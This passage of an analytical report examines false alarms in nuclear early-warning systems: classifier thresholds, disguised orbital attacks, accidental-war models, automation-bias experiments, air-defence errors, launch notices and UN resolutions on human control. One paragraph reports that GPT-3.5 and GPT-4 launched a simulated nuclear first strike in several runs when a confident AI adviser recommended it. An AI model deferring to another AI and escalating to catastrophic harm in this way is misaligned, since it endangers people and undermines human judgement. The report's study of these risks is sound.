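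Simulation could supply millions of events overnight, but it would measure the false-alarm rate only for harmless events that the designers had thought of. Testing could still feasibly show a rate below one in a thousand, which would take about 3,000 varied harmless events without a mistake. To justify a much lower rate for the whole warning system, engineers would have to rely on independent checks and have evidence that the checks were independent.

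### Why not raise the threshold?

A classifier usually produces a score, and its operators choose the threshold above which it raises an alarm. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes the system to miss more attacks. Marsh describes this trade-off as unavoidable, which is true when the sensors and classifier are fixed, but better data or a better classifier can reduce both kinds of error.

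The trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks can be steep. Suppose that the scores of harmless events and attacks follow two bell curves of equal width, with means 4.65 standard deviations apart. One threshold can then catch 99 per cent of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. If the operators raise the threshold, they will get fewer false alarms but miss more attacks.

| False-alarm rate | Attacks detected | Time between false alarms, at 78 events a year | Alarm is real, peacetime |
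|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 1.3 years | 1 in 7,900 |
| 0.1% | 94% | 13 years | 1 in 830 |
| 0.01% | 82% | 128 years | 1 in 96 |
| 0.001% | 65% | 1,280 years | 1 in 13 |
| 1 in a million | 46% | 12,800 years | 1 in 2.7 |

In the last row, the classifier misses more than half of all attacks, and an alarm is still more likely to be false than real. Real scores would not follow neat bell curves, and developers have the least data about the rare events at the far ends.

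If hundreds of missiles were in the air, a classifier that recognised only half of them would still give officers plenty of evidence of an attack. A high threshold for each object is therefore less dangerous in a massive strike than the table suggests, unless every missile shares the same unfamiliar feature and the classifier misses them all. The threshold is most dangerous when only one or a few missiles are launched, and an adversary who knew that the system ignored small attacks would have a reason to plan one.

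The US procedure partly addresses this problem by using several thresholds. A display conference takes a few minutes of the duty officers' time, so weak evidence is enough to justify one. A launch order should require far stronger evidence, because a mistaken one could kill millions of people. A sensitive classifier does little harm if its alarm only makes an analyst check the data more closely. The procedure works less well when the steps are only minutes apart, because there is little time to gather stronger evidence between them.

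### An attack disguised as a satellite launch

Some attacks might look harmless until shortly before impact, whatever threshold the classifier used. One possible example is the fractional orbital bombardment system, a weapon that enters orbit like a satellite and comes down on its target before completing a full circuit. The Soviet Union declared one operational in 1968 and began dismantling it in 1982. A Chinese test in 2021 revived interest in the idea, although Wright and Fetter conclude that such weapons are not a revolutionary advance.

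If US analysts recognised the booster as a weapon, they could notify the president as quickly as for an ICBM, but the time left to move leaders to safety or decide on a response would fall from about 20 minutes to 10. If the attacker passed the weapon off as a satellite, the first warning would come when it fired its engine to leave orbit, roughly four to nine minutes before impact. That could be too late even to convene a conference. Satellites also fire their engines to change orbit, so analysts might need part of that time to work out what the burn meant.

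A better classifier would not solve this. If a disguised attack and a real satellite launch produce identical data, d and f are equal, so by Bayes' rule an alarm does not change the odds of an attack. To catch the disguised attack, the classifier would have to flag every launch that resembled it. Russia and China launched 110 space rockets between them in 2025, so this could produce around two false alarms a week.

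Fear of such an attack could therefore do harm even if nobody attempted one. Wright and Fetter expect satellite launches to continue during a crisis, partly because countries will want to replace or add surveillance satellites. They warn that the development of disguised weapons could lead governments to shorten their decision times in a crisis, which would be destabilising. Leaders would then have less time to recognise an ordinary satellite launch as harmless.

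Wright and Fetter also consider such an attack "extremely risky" for the attacker. Most US nuclear forces would survive it, and the attacker could not be sure that it had killed everyone with the authority to order retaliation. It might also lack confidence in an untested weapon, but tests could reveal the programme. The usual public notice, two or three days before a launch, would make a sudden attack harder to hide. They think these uncertainties would usually deter an adversary, except in a crisis so severe that it already expected a US nuclear strike.

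This is a reason to leave the classifier's threshold unchanged and make the attack less attractive instead. Wright and Fetter suggest briefing a presidential successor in a secure place, banning flight tests that would demonstrate the weapon, and agreeing on strict notice rules for satellite launches during crises. They also mention that the United States might threaten to shoot down satellites launched without two days' notice in a crisis. That seems more dangerous, because launch dates often slip and notices can get lost, as Norway's apparently did in Moscow in 1995.

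### Models of accidental nuclear war

Several researchers have tried to estimate the probability of war from false-alarm counts. Marsh criticised two models from the early 1980s, arguing that people evaluate the data at each step and that only the president can order a launch. Bernard Bereanu's model assumed that a US warning would automatically trigger a US launch, which would automatically trigger a Soviet one. Linn Sennott and Brian Crissey's model treated every display conference on a possible threat as a false alarm, and assumed that retaliation would follow automatically if officers took too long to resolve one.

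#### Marsh's estimate

Marsh compared two policies, one of which might let the president launch after a single kind of sensor had reported an attack. She estimated one false alarm a year by dividing the six threat assessment conferences in NORAD's table by six years. Under this policy, the expected wait for an accidental war would be at least a year, and probably longer, because the alarm would have to last long enough to persuade the president.

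Under the other policy, which she described as the existing one, the president would wait for both kinds of sensor. She assumed that false alarms arrive at random and independently of each other. An ICBM takes about 30 minutes to arrive and launching a response takes at least three, so a second false alarm would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first. There are 525,600 minutes in a year, so the probability is

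27 / 525,600 ≈ 0.000051

With one false alarm a year, the expected wait is 19,467 years. For submarine-launched missiles, where the time available is nine minutes, it is 58,400 years. Marsh considered these figures cautious because she counted any two false alarms, even from the same kind of sensor.

The arithmetic is slightly off. NORAD's table covers seven years, so the rate is 0.86 false alarms a year and the wait for the ICBM case is about 26,500 years. The assumption of independence matters far more. If one false alarm in a hundred affected both kinds of sensor, the wait would fall to about a century. Marsh wrote that the sensor sites had no sign of a launch in all six cases, which would support her assumption. But one of the six was the Kuril Islands alarm, which officers dismissed because real missiles came down in Kamchatka, not because a second sensor had detected nothing.

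#### The estimate by Barrett and colleagues

Barrett and colleagues used the same NORAD figures in a broader model of the United States and Russia. They drew a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could end in a launch, and assigned a range of values to each uncertain step. They then ran the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn from those ranges. The average result was a 2 per cent chance of inadvertent nuclear war each year. The median was 0.9 per cent, and 90 per cent of results lay between 0.02 and 7 per cent.

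These figures include false alarms in both calm periods and crises. In a version where leaders never launch on a false alarm in calm periods, the average fell to 1 per cent and the median to 0.3 per cent. In the model, the yearly chance of a US-Russian crisis is most likely 2 per cent and at most 6 per cent, and each crisis lasts 13 to 30 days. Crises therefore take up a tiny share of the time, but they account for about half of the average risk. One reason is the assumption that both countries would require warnings from two kinds of sensor in calm periods but might act on a warning from one in a crisis.

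The model puts the average chance of nuclear war by mistake from crises alone at 1 per cent a year. It assumes that the chance of a crisis averages about 2.7 per cent a year, so more than a third of crises would end in such a war. This share is high mainly because of what the model assumes about leaders. No leader has had to decide whether to launch during a US-Russian crisis with an alarm at the highest level, so Barrett and colleagues let the probability of a launch take any value from 0 to 100 per cent, with an average of 50. This is a standard way to represent complete ignorance, but it also amounts to assuming that leaders are as likely to launch as not.

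For calm periods, Barrett and colleagues used one case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, in which they believed Russian leaders had considered a launch and decided against it. Under their formula, this case lowers the average chance of a launch from one in two to one in three. The evidence that President Yeltsin faced that decision is weak. If he did not, the formula goes back to one in two, so removing a frightening event from the record would raise the estimated risk. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their treatment of leaders' decisions may be the model's most obvious weakness.

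They also treat the Russian system as roughly equal to the American one. If Podvig is right that Soviet leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions before launching, a war started by a Russian false alarm is much less likely than the model implies. The false-alarm figures were already three decades old in 2013, and nobody outside the military can check whether they still apply. The model could also underestimate the risk because, as Barrett and colleagues point out, it leaves out many possible failures. They advise readers to give more weight to the ranges and trends than to any single result.

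The absence of an accidental war is only a weak test of estimates of its probability. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without one, from 1975 to 2012, rules out a yearly probability above about 8 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If the yearly probability were 2 per cent, the chance of avoiding an accidental war throughout that period would still have been 47 per cent. The record is also compatible with Marsh's far lower estimate.

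From the same table of conferences, one model gives an accidental war about every 19,000 years, and the other gives an average risk equivalent to one every 50 years. They differ in scope, since Marsh looked only at the United States in peacetime. But much of the gap comes from their assumptions about whether false alarms are independent and what leaders would do, and the conference counts can't show which assumptions are right.

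For the same reason, neither model can show how much a better classifier would reduce the risk of war. Barrett and colleagues tested the effect of making false alarms less frequent than in 1977 to 1983, and found that the risk fell by a smaller proportion than the number of alarms. This is mostly because of their statistical method, in which having fewer past alarms that officers stopped means less evidence that they would stop the next one. Real crews might face a similar problem, because people who rarely deal with false alarms get less practice at recognising them.

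## Does a crisis make a misreading more likely?

A false alarm is most dangerous in a crisis, when leaders already fear an attack. A crisis might also make false alarms more common, or make people more likely to believe them. Officers may expect an attack, accept weaker evidence of one and have less time to check it. Armed forces may act in ways that never appeared in a classifier's training data, and fighting may damage or jam the sensors. Researchers have run experiments on how people respond to wrong advice from a machine, but the evidence on the other points comes mostly from wars and calculations.

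### Do people follow a machine that is wrong?

Automation bias can make people act on a false alarm, or overlook a real danger because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, makes people reject a machine's advice even when the machine has a good record.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. They then usually received advice, randomly right or wrong, from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could change their answers. After AI advice, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched 20 per cent of the time, those with some background 25 per cent, and those with the most 16 per cent. Participants switched three or four percentage points more often when they had less time or when more of the aircraft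 was hidden. Some of this switching was sensible, because some of the advice was correct.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier sample. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to know that the AI was wrong, the cadets followed its bad advice about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores. Both groups appeared to reject correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, but that figure probably includes many people who had already given the right answer, because the number of rounds counted matches the total number of easy rounds with AI advice.

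The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when the instructions said testing was still under way. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-judged trust. But the advice was right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so neither description was evidence of its accuracy. Warning officers might likewise trust software that had passed its tests, even if those tests included nothing like the event the officers were assessing.

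*AI-nuclear integration*, an undergraduate thesis by Tao, reports an experiment much closer to nuclear warning. In it, 113 people went through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had 105 seconds to study 25 warning indicators and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four, they learned whether North Korea had attacked. In the fifth, the indicators suggested little danger, but an AI adviser put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 per cent and recommended a strike.

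| Group | Launched in the last crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI adviser | 8.8% |
| AI adviser that had been right every time | 31.4% |
| AI adviser that had made one obvious mistake | 9.1% |

These percentages correspond to about 3 people out of 34, 11 out of 35 and 4 out of 44, so the whole effect comes from about eight people. Most participants had no relevant expertise, and no group received the same advice from a human, so any confident adviser might have swayed them. They were also deciding whether to start a nuclear war, which is a different task from judging whether a radar track is real.

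Tao gave the same crises to two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Without the adviser, neither model launched in the last crisis. With an adviser that had always been right, GPT-3.5 launched in nine out of ten runs and GPT-4 in four out of ten. Both models are now several generations old, but the result is a reason to be careful about using one AI model to check another if the checker can read the first model's conclusion.

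In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about hypothetical AI systems with varying features. The officers said they would trust a system more if it was precise, under some human control and subject to international oversight. Lushenko concludes that this contradicts earlier claims that soldiers defer to machines uncritically. But the survey measured what officers said they would trust, and an officer with sound principles might still accept a false alarm when given three minutes to judge it.

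A more informative screen may not help. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI adviser was right three-quarters of the time. As its display became richer, people followed correct advice more often, up from 68 to 77 per cent, but overrode wrong advice less often, down from 44 to 35 per cent. The extra information made them trust the adviser more without helping them tell good advice from bad.

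Wrong advice can also discourage people from admitting uncertainty. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this even when participants were paid for accuracy, although the payments made them somewhat more willing to withhold judgement. Similarly, a warning team might report medium confidence because the software had named a missile type, when it should have said that it could not tell.

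These experiments show that people sometimes follow a machine against the evidence, and that training and experience of failure may reduce this. None of them varied how strongly people expected an attack, so they don't show how much a crisis would add to the risk of a misreading.

### Would officers have less time to check?

US warning teams have only about three minutes to assess a launch, even outside a crisis. In a crisis, they may have to assess several doubtful events at once, and leaders who fear a surprise attack may demand quicker answers. Submarines may also have moved closer to their targets, which would shorten their missiles' flight time.

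Time pressure seems to make people rely slightly more on AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 participants made estimates from medical images and then saw an AI's estimate. On average, they moved 48 per cent of the way towards the AI's estimate without time pressure and 54 per cent with it, a small but statistically significant difference. If someone's first estimate was 20 and the AI's was 40, the final answer would be 29.6 without time pressure and 30.8 with it.

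Other results suggest the opposite. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, cites an experiment in which people accepted AI recommendations more often when they had more time. It also cites one in which people under time pressure decided faster, and about as accurately, when they received advice before forming their own view. US warning teams work in roughly that order, because software processes the satellite data before anyone assigns a confidence level. This saves time, but it leaves officers without an independent first judgment to compare with the computer's output.

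The effect of high stakes is also unclear. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake tended to defer more to wrong advice, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants who took longer rejected more advice, both wrong and correct. The stakes in such experiments are tiny compared with those of a nuclear alarm.

### Would they accept weaker evidence?

Officers who think an attack has become more likely have good reason to raise an alarm on weaker evidence. If the odds of an attack rise a hundredfold, and a false alarm and a missed attack would each do as much harm as before, evidence a hundred times weaker is enough to justify an alarm.

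The bell-curve example used earlier for alarm thresholds shows what this does to false alarms. Suppose that a classifier catches 82 per cent of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent. In a crisis, officers raise their estimate that a doubtful event is an attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, which multiplies the odds by 101. The two curves are 4.65 standard deviations apart, so the best threshold falls by

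ln(101) / 4.65 ≈ 1 standard deviation

The classifier now catches 97 per cent of attacks, but its false-alarm rate rises 32-fold to 0.32 per cent. About three alarms in four will be real if the officers are right about the danger, but only about three in a hundred if they are wrong and the chance of an attack is still 1 in 10,000.

Governments keep their thresholds secret, but people can accept weaker evidence of an attack without changing the software. NORAD did so in the Cold War by letting intelligence confirm a sensor's warning. Podvig thinks the Soviet General Staff could probably put its forces and command centres on higher readiness in a crisis before leaders sent the preliminary command. This would have left fewer steps between an alarm and a launch, although it would not have changed what the sensors detected.

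### Would unfamiliar activity confuse a classifier?

Software that only sorts rocket plumes will not react to bombers dispersing or submarines leaving port. These movements can affect software that also uses intelligence reports, as the Defense Innovation Unit wants its "Synthesis Engine" to do.

People have had trouble interpreting such movements too. In 1983 parts of the Soviet armed forces went on unusual alert during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that simulated a nuclear war. Sankaran recounts that Leonard Perroots, a US Air Force general, recommended against raising American readiness in response. A later review for the president called this "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because Perroots did not know how much the political situation had changed. A program trained on ordinary exercises would have had few examples of such an alert to learn from, and would have lacked the instinct Perroots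 relied on.

A plume classifier would have more difficulty if the crisis brought more rockets, such as conventional missiles, test launches meant as signals and hurried launches to replace satellites. The table shows how false alarms could mount up over 30 days. It starts from the 78 doubtful events that NORAD's officers judged in 1979, or 6.4 in 30 days, and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, then applies invented increases.

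| Doubtful events in 30 days | False-alarm rate | Average number of false alarms | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 | 1% | 0.06 | 6% |
| 6.4 | 5% | 0.3 | 27% |
| 64 | 1% | 0.6 | 47% |
| 64 | 5% | 3.2 | 96% |

Recent wars have made some of this activity more familiar. US developers should now have many examples of conventional salvos, but they have far fewer examples of how nuclear powers behave when they confront each other directly.

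### What if the sensors are damaged?

In late May 2024, Ukrainian drones attacked two Russian early-warning radars, one at Armavir in southern Russia and the other near Orsk, close to Kazakhstan. Satellite images showed damage at Armavir, but the effect at Orsk was less clear. Both radars face south, so damage to them could weaken Russia's ability to detect missiles coming from the Mediterranean or the Indian Ocean, but it would not hide US ICBMs, which would come over the Arctic. Russia did not publish how much coverage it lost, or for how long.

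US officials told reporters that the attacks worried them. Russian doctrine says Russia may use nuclear weapons if an attack on its military sites would disrupt its nuclear response. Russia did not use them, and there is no public evidence that the damage caused a false alarm. The case shows that a conventional war can damage a nuclear warning system, but it is not an example of a misreading.

A damaged radar can't confirm or contradict a satellite warning. If commanders still require both sensors to agree, they may miss an attack from the direction the radar covered. If they rely on satellites alone, they lose most of their protection from false alarms. In the earlier two-sensor example, false alarms would then come about every 15 months instead of once in 128 years.

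A learned classifier that combines satellite and radar data also needs an input that marks missing data. If the software records a failed radar as detecting zero objects, the classifier will treat the loss of coverage as evidence that the sky is empty. Jamming could have the opposite effect by creating false echoes. Developers can prepare the classifier by hiding some sensor data during training, but they would have to guess which sensors an enemy would damage and how.

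### Two mistakes by air-defence crews

Wartime air defence offers better evidence of how crews on alert misidentify real objects. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Patriot batteries, which defend against aircraft and missiles, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

The machines made the initial mistakes. One Patriot classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft failed to identify it. The F/A-18 appeared to be a ballistic missile. People then failed to correct the errors. Horowitz and colleagues point out that the crews had the final decision on firing in both cases, but that Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question". Horowitz and Kahn add that established practice favoured the automatic settings. The Army had therefore partly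 taught the crews to trust the system.

On 8 January 2020 Iran's air defences were on alert for an American counter-attack, hours after Iran had fired missiles at US forces in Iraq. A crew near Tehran mistook a Ukrainian airliner, Flight PS752, for a hostile target and fired two missiles at it, killing all 176 people on board. According to Iran's aviation authority, the crew had moved its equipment and failed to realign it with north, so its display showed the airliner more than 100 degrees from its true direction. The crew could not reach its command centre and fired without the approval its orders required. Canada's government later called Iran's account incomplete and blamed senior officials as well, partly because they had left the airspace open to civilian flights.

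If the Iranian account is right, the fatal errors were human. The radar detected a real aircraft, but people had set up the radar wrongly and decided that the aircraft was hostile. A good classifier with access to civilian flight data might have prevented the disaster.

Neither case is a close match for nuclear warning. An air-defence crew can fire by itself, often has a minute or less, and may die if it waits. A nuclear warning has to pass through several command posts and reach a national leader before any response. Air-defence crews in a war also face frequent real attacks, so their suspicion is often justified. Hurried set-up and broken communications are the problems most likely to recur in nuclear warning. Both had contributed to the false alarms of the Cuban missile crisis.

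Distrusting a machine can be just as deadly. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A warning team expecting an attack might likewise overrule a classifier that had correctly labelled a rocket harmless.

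### Why did past nuclear alarms end harmlessly?

No known false alarm has led to a nuclear launch, even though some happened in very tense periods, including the Cuban missile crisis and the autumn of 1983. Podvig attributes this partly to Soviet operators' low opinion of their equipment. In the mid-1970s, for example, a fault automatically sent an order for combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. Only one centre put its unit on alert, and the others recognised the order as a mistake.

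Soviet officers expected a nuclear war to grow out of a long crisis or a conventional war. This helped Petrov dismiss the 1983 alarm because, although relations were bad, the two countries were not in a direct military confrontation. During such a confrontation, the same expectation would make an alarm more believable. Officers could still doubt a false alarm because they distrusted the equipment, but no longer because they thought an attack was unlikely.

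The record from real crises is too small to show which would matter more. Officers dismissed both alarms of 28 October 1962 partly because the predicted impact time passed without an explosion, a test that works only if nobody acts before then.

A crisis also brings senior officers to their posts and gives everyone more reason to check other sources, which could catch mistakes that a tired duty crew would miss. But it also brings leaders into the call sooner, and they may not judge an alarm better than the analysts. To study such decisions, Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt put Princeton students and Washington policy professionals in a virtual-reality simulation of a nuclear crisis in 2021. Princeton's programme on science and global security says the results cast doubt on whether a president facing an incoming strike would decide as rationally as US policy assumes. In *Towards a better understanding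 of human bias in nuclear decision making*, Pogrebna and Paul likewise warn that mental shortcuts are especially harmful in crises, though their evidence comes from an expert workshop and historical cases.

A crisis can also make leaders more careful. Podvig sees some evidence that fear of escalation over Ukraine has made all sides more cautious in judging events, but he still thinks the potential for a catastrophic misunderstanding is higher than it has been in decades. A Russian move to a launch-on-warning policy would add to the danger.

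### Would a more reliable system weaken operators' distrust?

A crisis would probably make a misreading more likely. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied. In Tao's experiment, a single obvious failure brought the launch rate back to that of people with no adviser.

Operators of a very reliable system would rarely see it fail. If a false alarm occurred every 15 months, an officer on a three-year posting would experience two or three. If one occurred every 128 years, about 98 per cent of officers would never experience any.

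Fewer false alarms could still reduce the danger even if officers trusted the system more. Suppose a new classifier cuts false alarms to a hundredth of their old number, and officers become 3.5 times as likely to accept each one, roughly the difference between Tao's two groups with an AI adviser. They would still accept about 3.5% as many false alarms as before. Trust would have to grow far more than that to make the better classifier more dangerous overall.

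The calculation changes if the classifier is reliable only in peacetime. If unfamiliar rockets or damaged sensors raised its error rate to the old level, officers would believe three and a half times as many false alarms as their more sceptical predecessors did. Their trust would come from years of watching the software classify ordinary launches correctly, which is poor evidence of how it would perform in a crisis.

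## What keeps a misreading from becoming a launch, and what is missing?

Some safeguards involve announcing a rocket launch beforehand. Others help officers recognise what they have detected, and still others slow the decision that follows. Each can be judged by whether it would have stopped people from treating a harmless launch or a falling object as an attack.

### Notices of planned launches

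In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to announce any missile launch that would go beyond their own territory toward the other country. They also promised to contact each other at once if their warning systems detected unidentified objects that could create a risk of nuclear war. That promise would have applied to the Mount Hebo alarm of 1979, but officers there had only a few minutes, and the hotline between the capitals carried written messages, which took time to draft, translate and answer.

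The 1971 agreement did not cover the Kuril Islands launches of March 1980 because the missiles landed in Kamchatka, on Soviet territory. A second agreement closed this gap in 1988. It requires at least 24 hours' notice of every ICBM or SLBM launch, with the planned date, launch area and impact area. If NORAD's officers had known that the missiles were due to land in Kamchatka, they would have had good reason to doubt a threat fan that reached Oregon. They might still have opened a conference, since Marsh found that officers treated even predicted tests as unknown threats until the impact point was clear.

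Neither agreement covers ordinary satellite launchers or research rockets. The Hague Code of Conduct, a political commitment dating from 2002, asks members to announce ballistic missile and space launches, including the type of rocket, the time window, the launch area and the planned direction. More than 140 countries have joined, including the United States, Russia, India and Norway. China, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and North Korea have not, and in the code's first decade neither the United States nor Russia sent notices consistently.

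| Arrangement | Kuril training shots, 1980 | Norwegian research rocket, 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 agreement | No notice required | Not covered |
| 1988 agreement | Would have required notice | Not covered |
| Hague Code, 2002 | Would have called for notice | Unclear, because the code does not name research rockets |
| Joint warning centre, agreed in 2000 | Could have shared data on the launch | Could have shared data, once it covered other countries' launches |

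Russia and China agreed in 2009 to tell each other about launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets, and extended the arrangement for ten years in 2020. India and Pakistan have given each other at least three days' notice of ballistic missile tests since 2005. Their agreement does not cover cruise missiles, and no country can give advance notice of an accidental launch. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan and did not publicly admit it until two days later.

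The United States and China have no such agreement. China did give Washington some notice before it fired an ICBM into the Pacific in September 2024, and the Pentagon welcomed this as a step in the right direction. For Chinese satellite launches, US analysts have to rely on public warnings to pilots and ships and on their own intelligence.

New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It required the two countries to exchange data on the numbers, locations and movements of their missiles, but Russia stopped doing so in 2023. The 1988 agreement is separate and still in force, and Russia said in 2023 that it would keep sending launch notices under it. The 1971 agreement and a 1989 agreement on announcing one large heavy-bomber exercise each year are also still in force. The governments do not publish these notices, so outsiders cannot easily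 check how regularly they are still sent.

#### How much is a notice worth?

An attacker could also send a notice, so officers cannot treat one as proof that a launch is harmless. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose operators announce 99 per cent of harmless launches and an attacker would announce a disguised attack 10 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, a notice then divides the odds of an attack by about ten (0.10 divided by 0.99), while a missing notice multiplies them by 90 (0.90 divided by 0.01).

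The more reliable launch notices are, the more suspicious a launch without one looks. The United States, Russia and China launch about 300 space rockets a year, so if 1 per cent of the notices went missing, about three launches a year would look far more suspicious to officers than they were. The notice for the Norwegian rocket launched in 1995, for example, apparently never reached the radar crew. Sending notices straight to the warning centres in a computer-readable form would reduce this risk. It would add little risk of missing a real attack if the software used a notice only to lower its estimate of the threat, never to delete a track.

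Norway revised its launch-notification procedure after 1995, though public accounts give few details. In December 2018 NASA launched two Black Brant XII rockets from Andøya on the same day, with no publicly known alarm. Better notices may have helped, but Russian crews also had 23 years to learn what such a rocket looks like.

Governments can also postpone a launch that might be misread. The United States delayed a Minuteman III test in March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, and another that August, while China was holding exercises around Taiwan. These delays sacrificed some test data but did not reduce warning time. However, a country at war cannot postpone every launch.

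### The joint warning centre that never opened

Shared sensor data could help even when a notice had gone missing. At the end of 1999, the United States and Russia feared computers would fail when the year changed to 2000, so Russian officers joined American ones at an air base in Colorado to watch missile-warning data together. Over the New Year, they saw evidence of short-range missiles Russia was firing at Chechnya and could discuss them immediately.

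In June 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to make this permanent with a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. Each country would report the launches its sensors detected, beginning with American and Russian missiles and later adding other countries' rockets. A further agreement that December added notices before and after launches, and encouraged the two countries to report satellites they brought down deliberately. The centre was due to open in 2001, but disputes over taxes and legal liability delayed it, and then relations worsened. Presidents Obama and Medvedev tried to revive it in 2009, but it never opened.

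The centre could have given Russian officers the fact they most needed in 1995, the rocket's launch site. Their radar could not show whether the rocket had come from a submarine or from land, but US infrared satellites could have shown that it took off from Andøya, a known research range. That information would have made a Trident attack look much less likely.

Russian officers would still have had to believe data from the country they suspected of attacking them. That is easier in peacetime, when a single odd track is the only worrying sign, than in a crisis. Such data would be safest as extra information that the receiving country could compare with its own sensor readings. A rule that let the other country's "all clear" cancel an alarm would invite deception and could lead to a missed attack.

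### Re-entry predictions and shared catalogues

The US military publishes predictions for large objects that are about to fall out of orbit, updating them from about four days to two hours before expected re-entry. Even two hours ahead, the predicted time can be wrong by about 24 minutes either way, so a warning crew needs to match a suspicious track to the object's orbital plane rather than to the predicted time.

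This matching would probably have identified the falling object that the PARCS radar in North Dakota reported as a missile in 1979. It might also have explained the Mount Hebo alarm a few weeks later, if that radar was tracking a rocket body. It would not have helped with the Norwegian rocket, because that rocket had never been in orbit.

The software should miss few attacks if it also checks the track's speed and angle. An SLBM comes down too steeply and too slowly to be mistaken for an object falling out of orbit, even if it crosses the orbital plane of a catalogued object. The software could still miss a weapon already in orbit, because the catalogue would list the weapon as a satellite.

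Public catalogues also have gaps. The US catalogue leaves out the orbits of many American military satellites. When a 20-tonne Chinese rocket stage fell back uncontrolled in July 2022, the head of NASA complained that China had not shared its trajectory data. A country with good radars of its own can fill most of these gaps, but one with few sensors depends on what others publish.

### Promises of human control

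On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that their countries should "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was the first joint US-Chinese statement of its kind, and it rules out a system that fires by itself. It covers only the final decision, so either country could still use a classifier that mislabels a research rocket as an ICBM.

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23, 2025) is broader. It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies saying that such systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. Mexico led the work on the text. The assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United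 Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the votes against came from Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

In its *Explanation of vote after the vote* (2025), delivered also on behalf of Britain and the United States, France complained that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, but did not object to human control itself. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that Russia thought it premature to discuss the subject at the assembly before the nuclear powers had discussed it among themselves. China, India and Pakistan abstained. Pakistan argued that the text ignored risks outside command systems and differences in how nuclear states run those systems. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on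 Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) shows that a harsher American complaint, about "a global governance regime" for AI, concerned a separate resolution on military AI in general.

The complaint about benefits has some basis. The resolution mentions AI's possible uses in verifying disarmament and says generally that AI should help reduce risk, but it does not mention that better software might reduce false alarms. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), an analysis from an Indian think tank, lists this among the reasons states want AI in their warning systems. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but told the committee that the text could have better highlighted how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). This omission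 is a weak reason to vote against human control, though, since a state can use AI to process warnings and still comply with the resolution.

France, Britain and the United States also restated their own promise to keep humans involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. This promise is broader than the Biden-Xi statement because it covers "informing" decisions, and a missile warning informs the president's decision. Read plainly, it means a person must take part in judging the warning. It sets no requirement for what that person must be able to see or how much time they should have.

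Switzerland raised this problem too, saying that the resolution did not specify how to ensure human control over nuclear weapons. RSIS also asks how states should define control and oversight, and how anyone could hold them accountable for systems they keep secret. Foreign inspectors cannot see whether an officer examined an alarm or just clicked to accept it, though they can count silos from satellite photographs.

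The resolution is not binding, but it put the subject on the provisional agenda of the 2026 session, where its sponsors could propose a more detailed text. A separate resolution on military AI led to a three-day meeting on that topic between governments and outside groups in Geneva in June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes it as the first such gathering under UN auspices. Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* reports that in early December the 75 countries that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons asked nuclear-armed states to keep those weapons under human control, but that the nuclear powers did not attend their conference.

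Promises to keep people in control would not have prevented any of the Cold War's misreadings, because people were already in control during every false alarm. The promises protect human review, which is how officers caught the mistakes.

### Why a person who sees only the verdict adds little

An officer whose screen shows only "ICBM, high confidence" cannot tell a true alarm from a false one. Suppose the classifier detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises an alarm for 1 per cent of harmless events, as in the earlier example. If the officer distrusts it and rejects half of its alarms at random, the system detects 49.5 per cent of attacks and passes on 0.5 per cent of harmless events. Both rates have halved, so an alarm that gets through is no more likely to be real than before.

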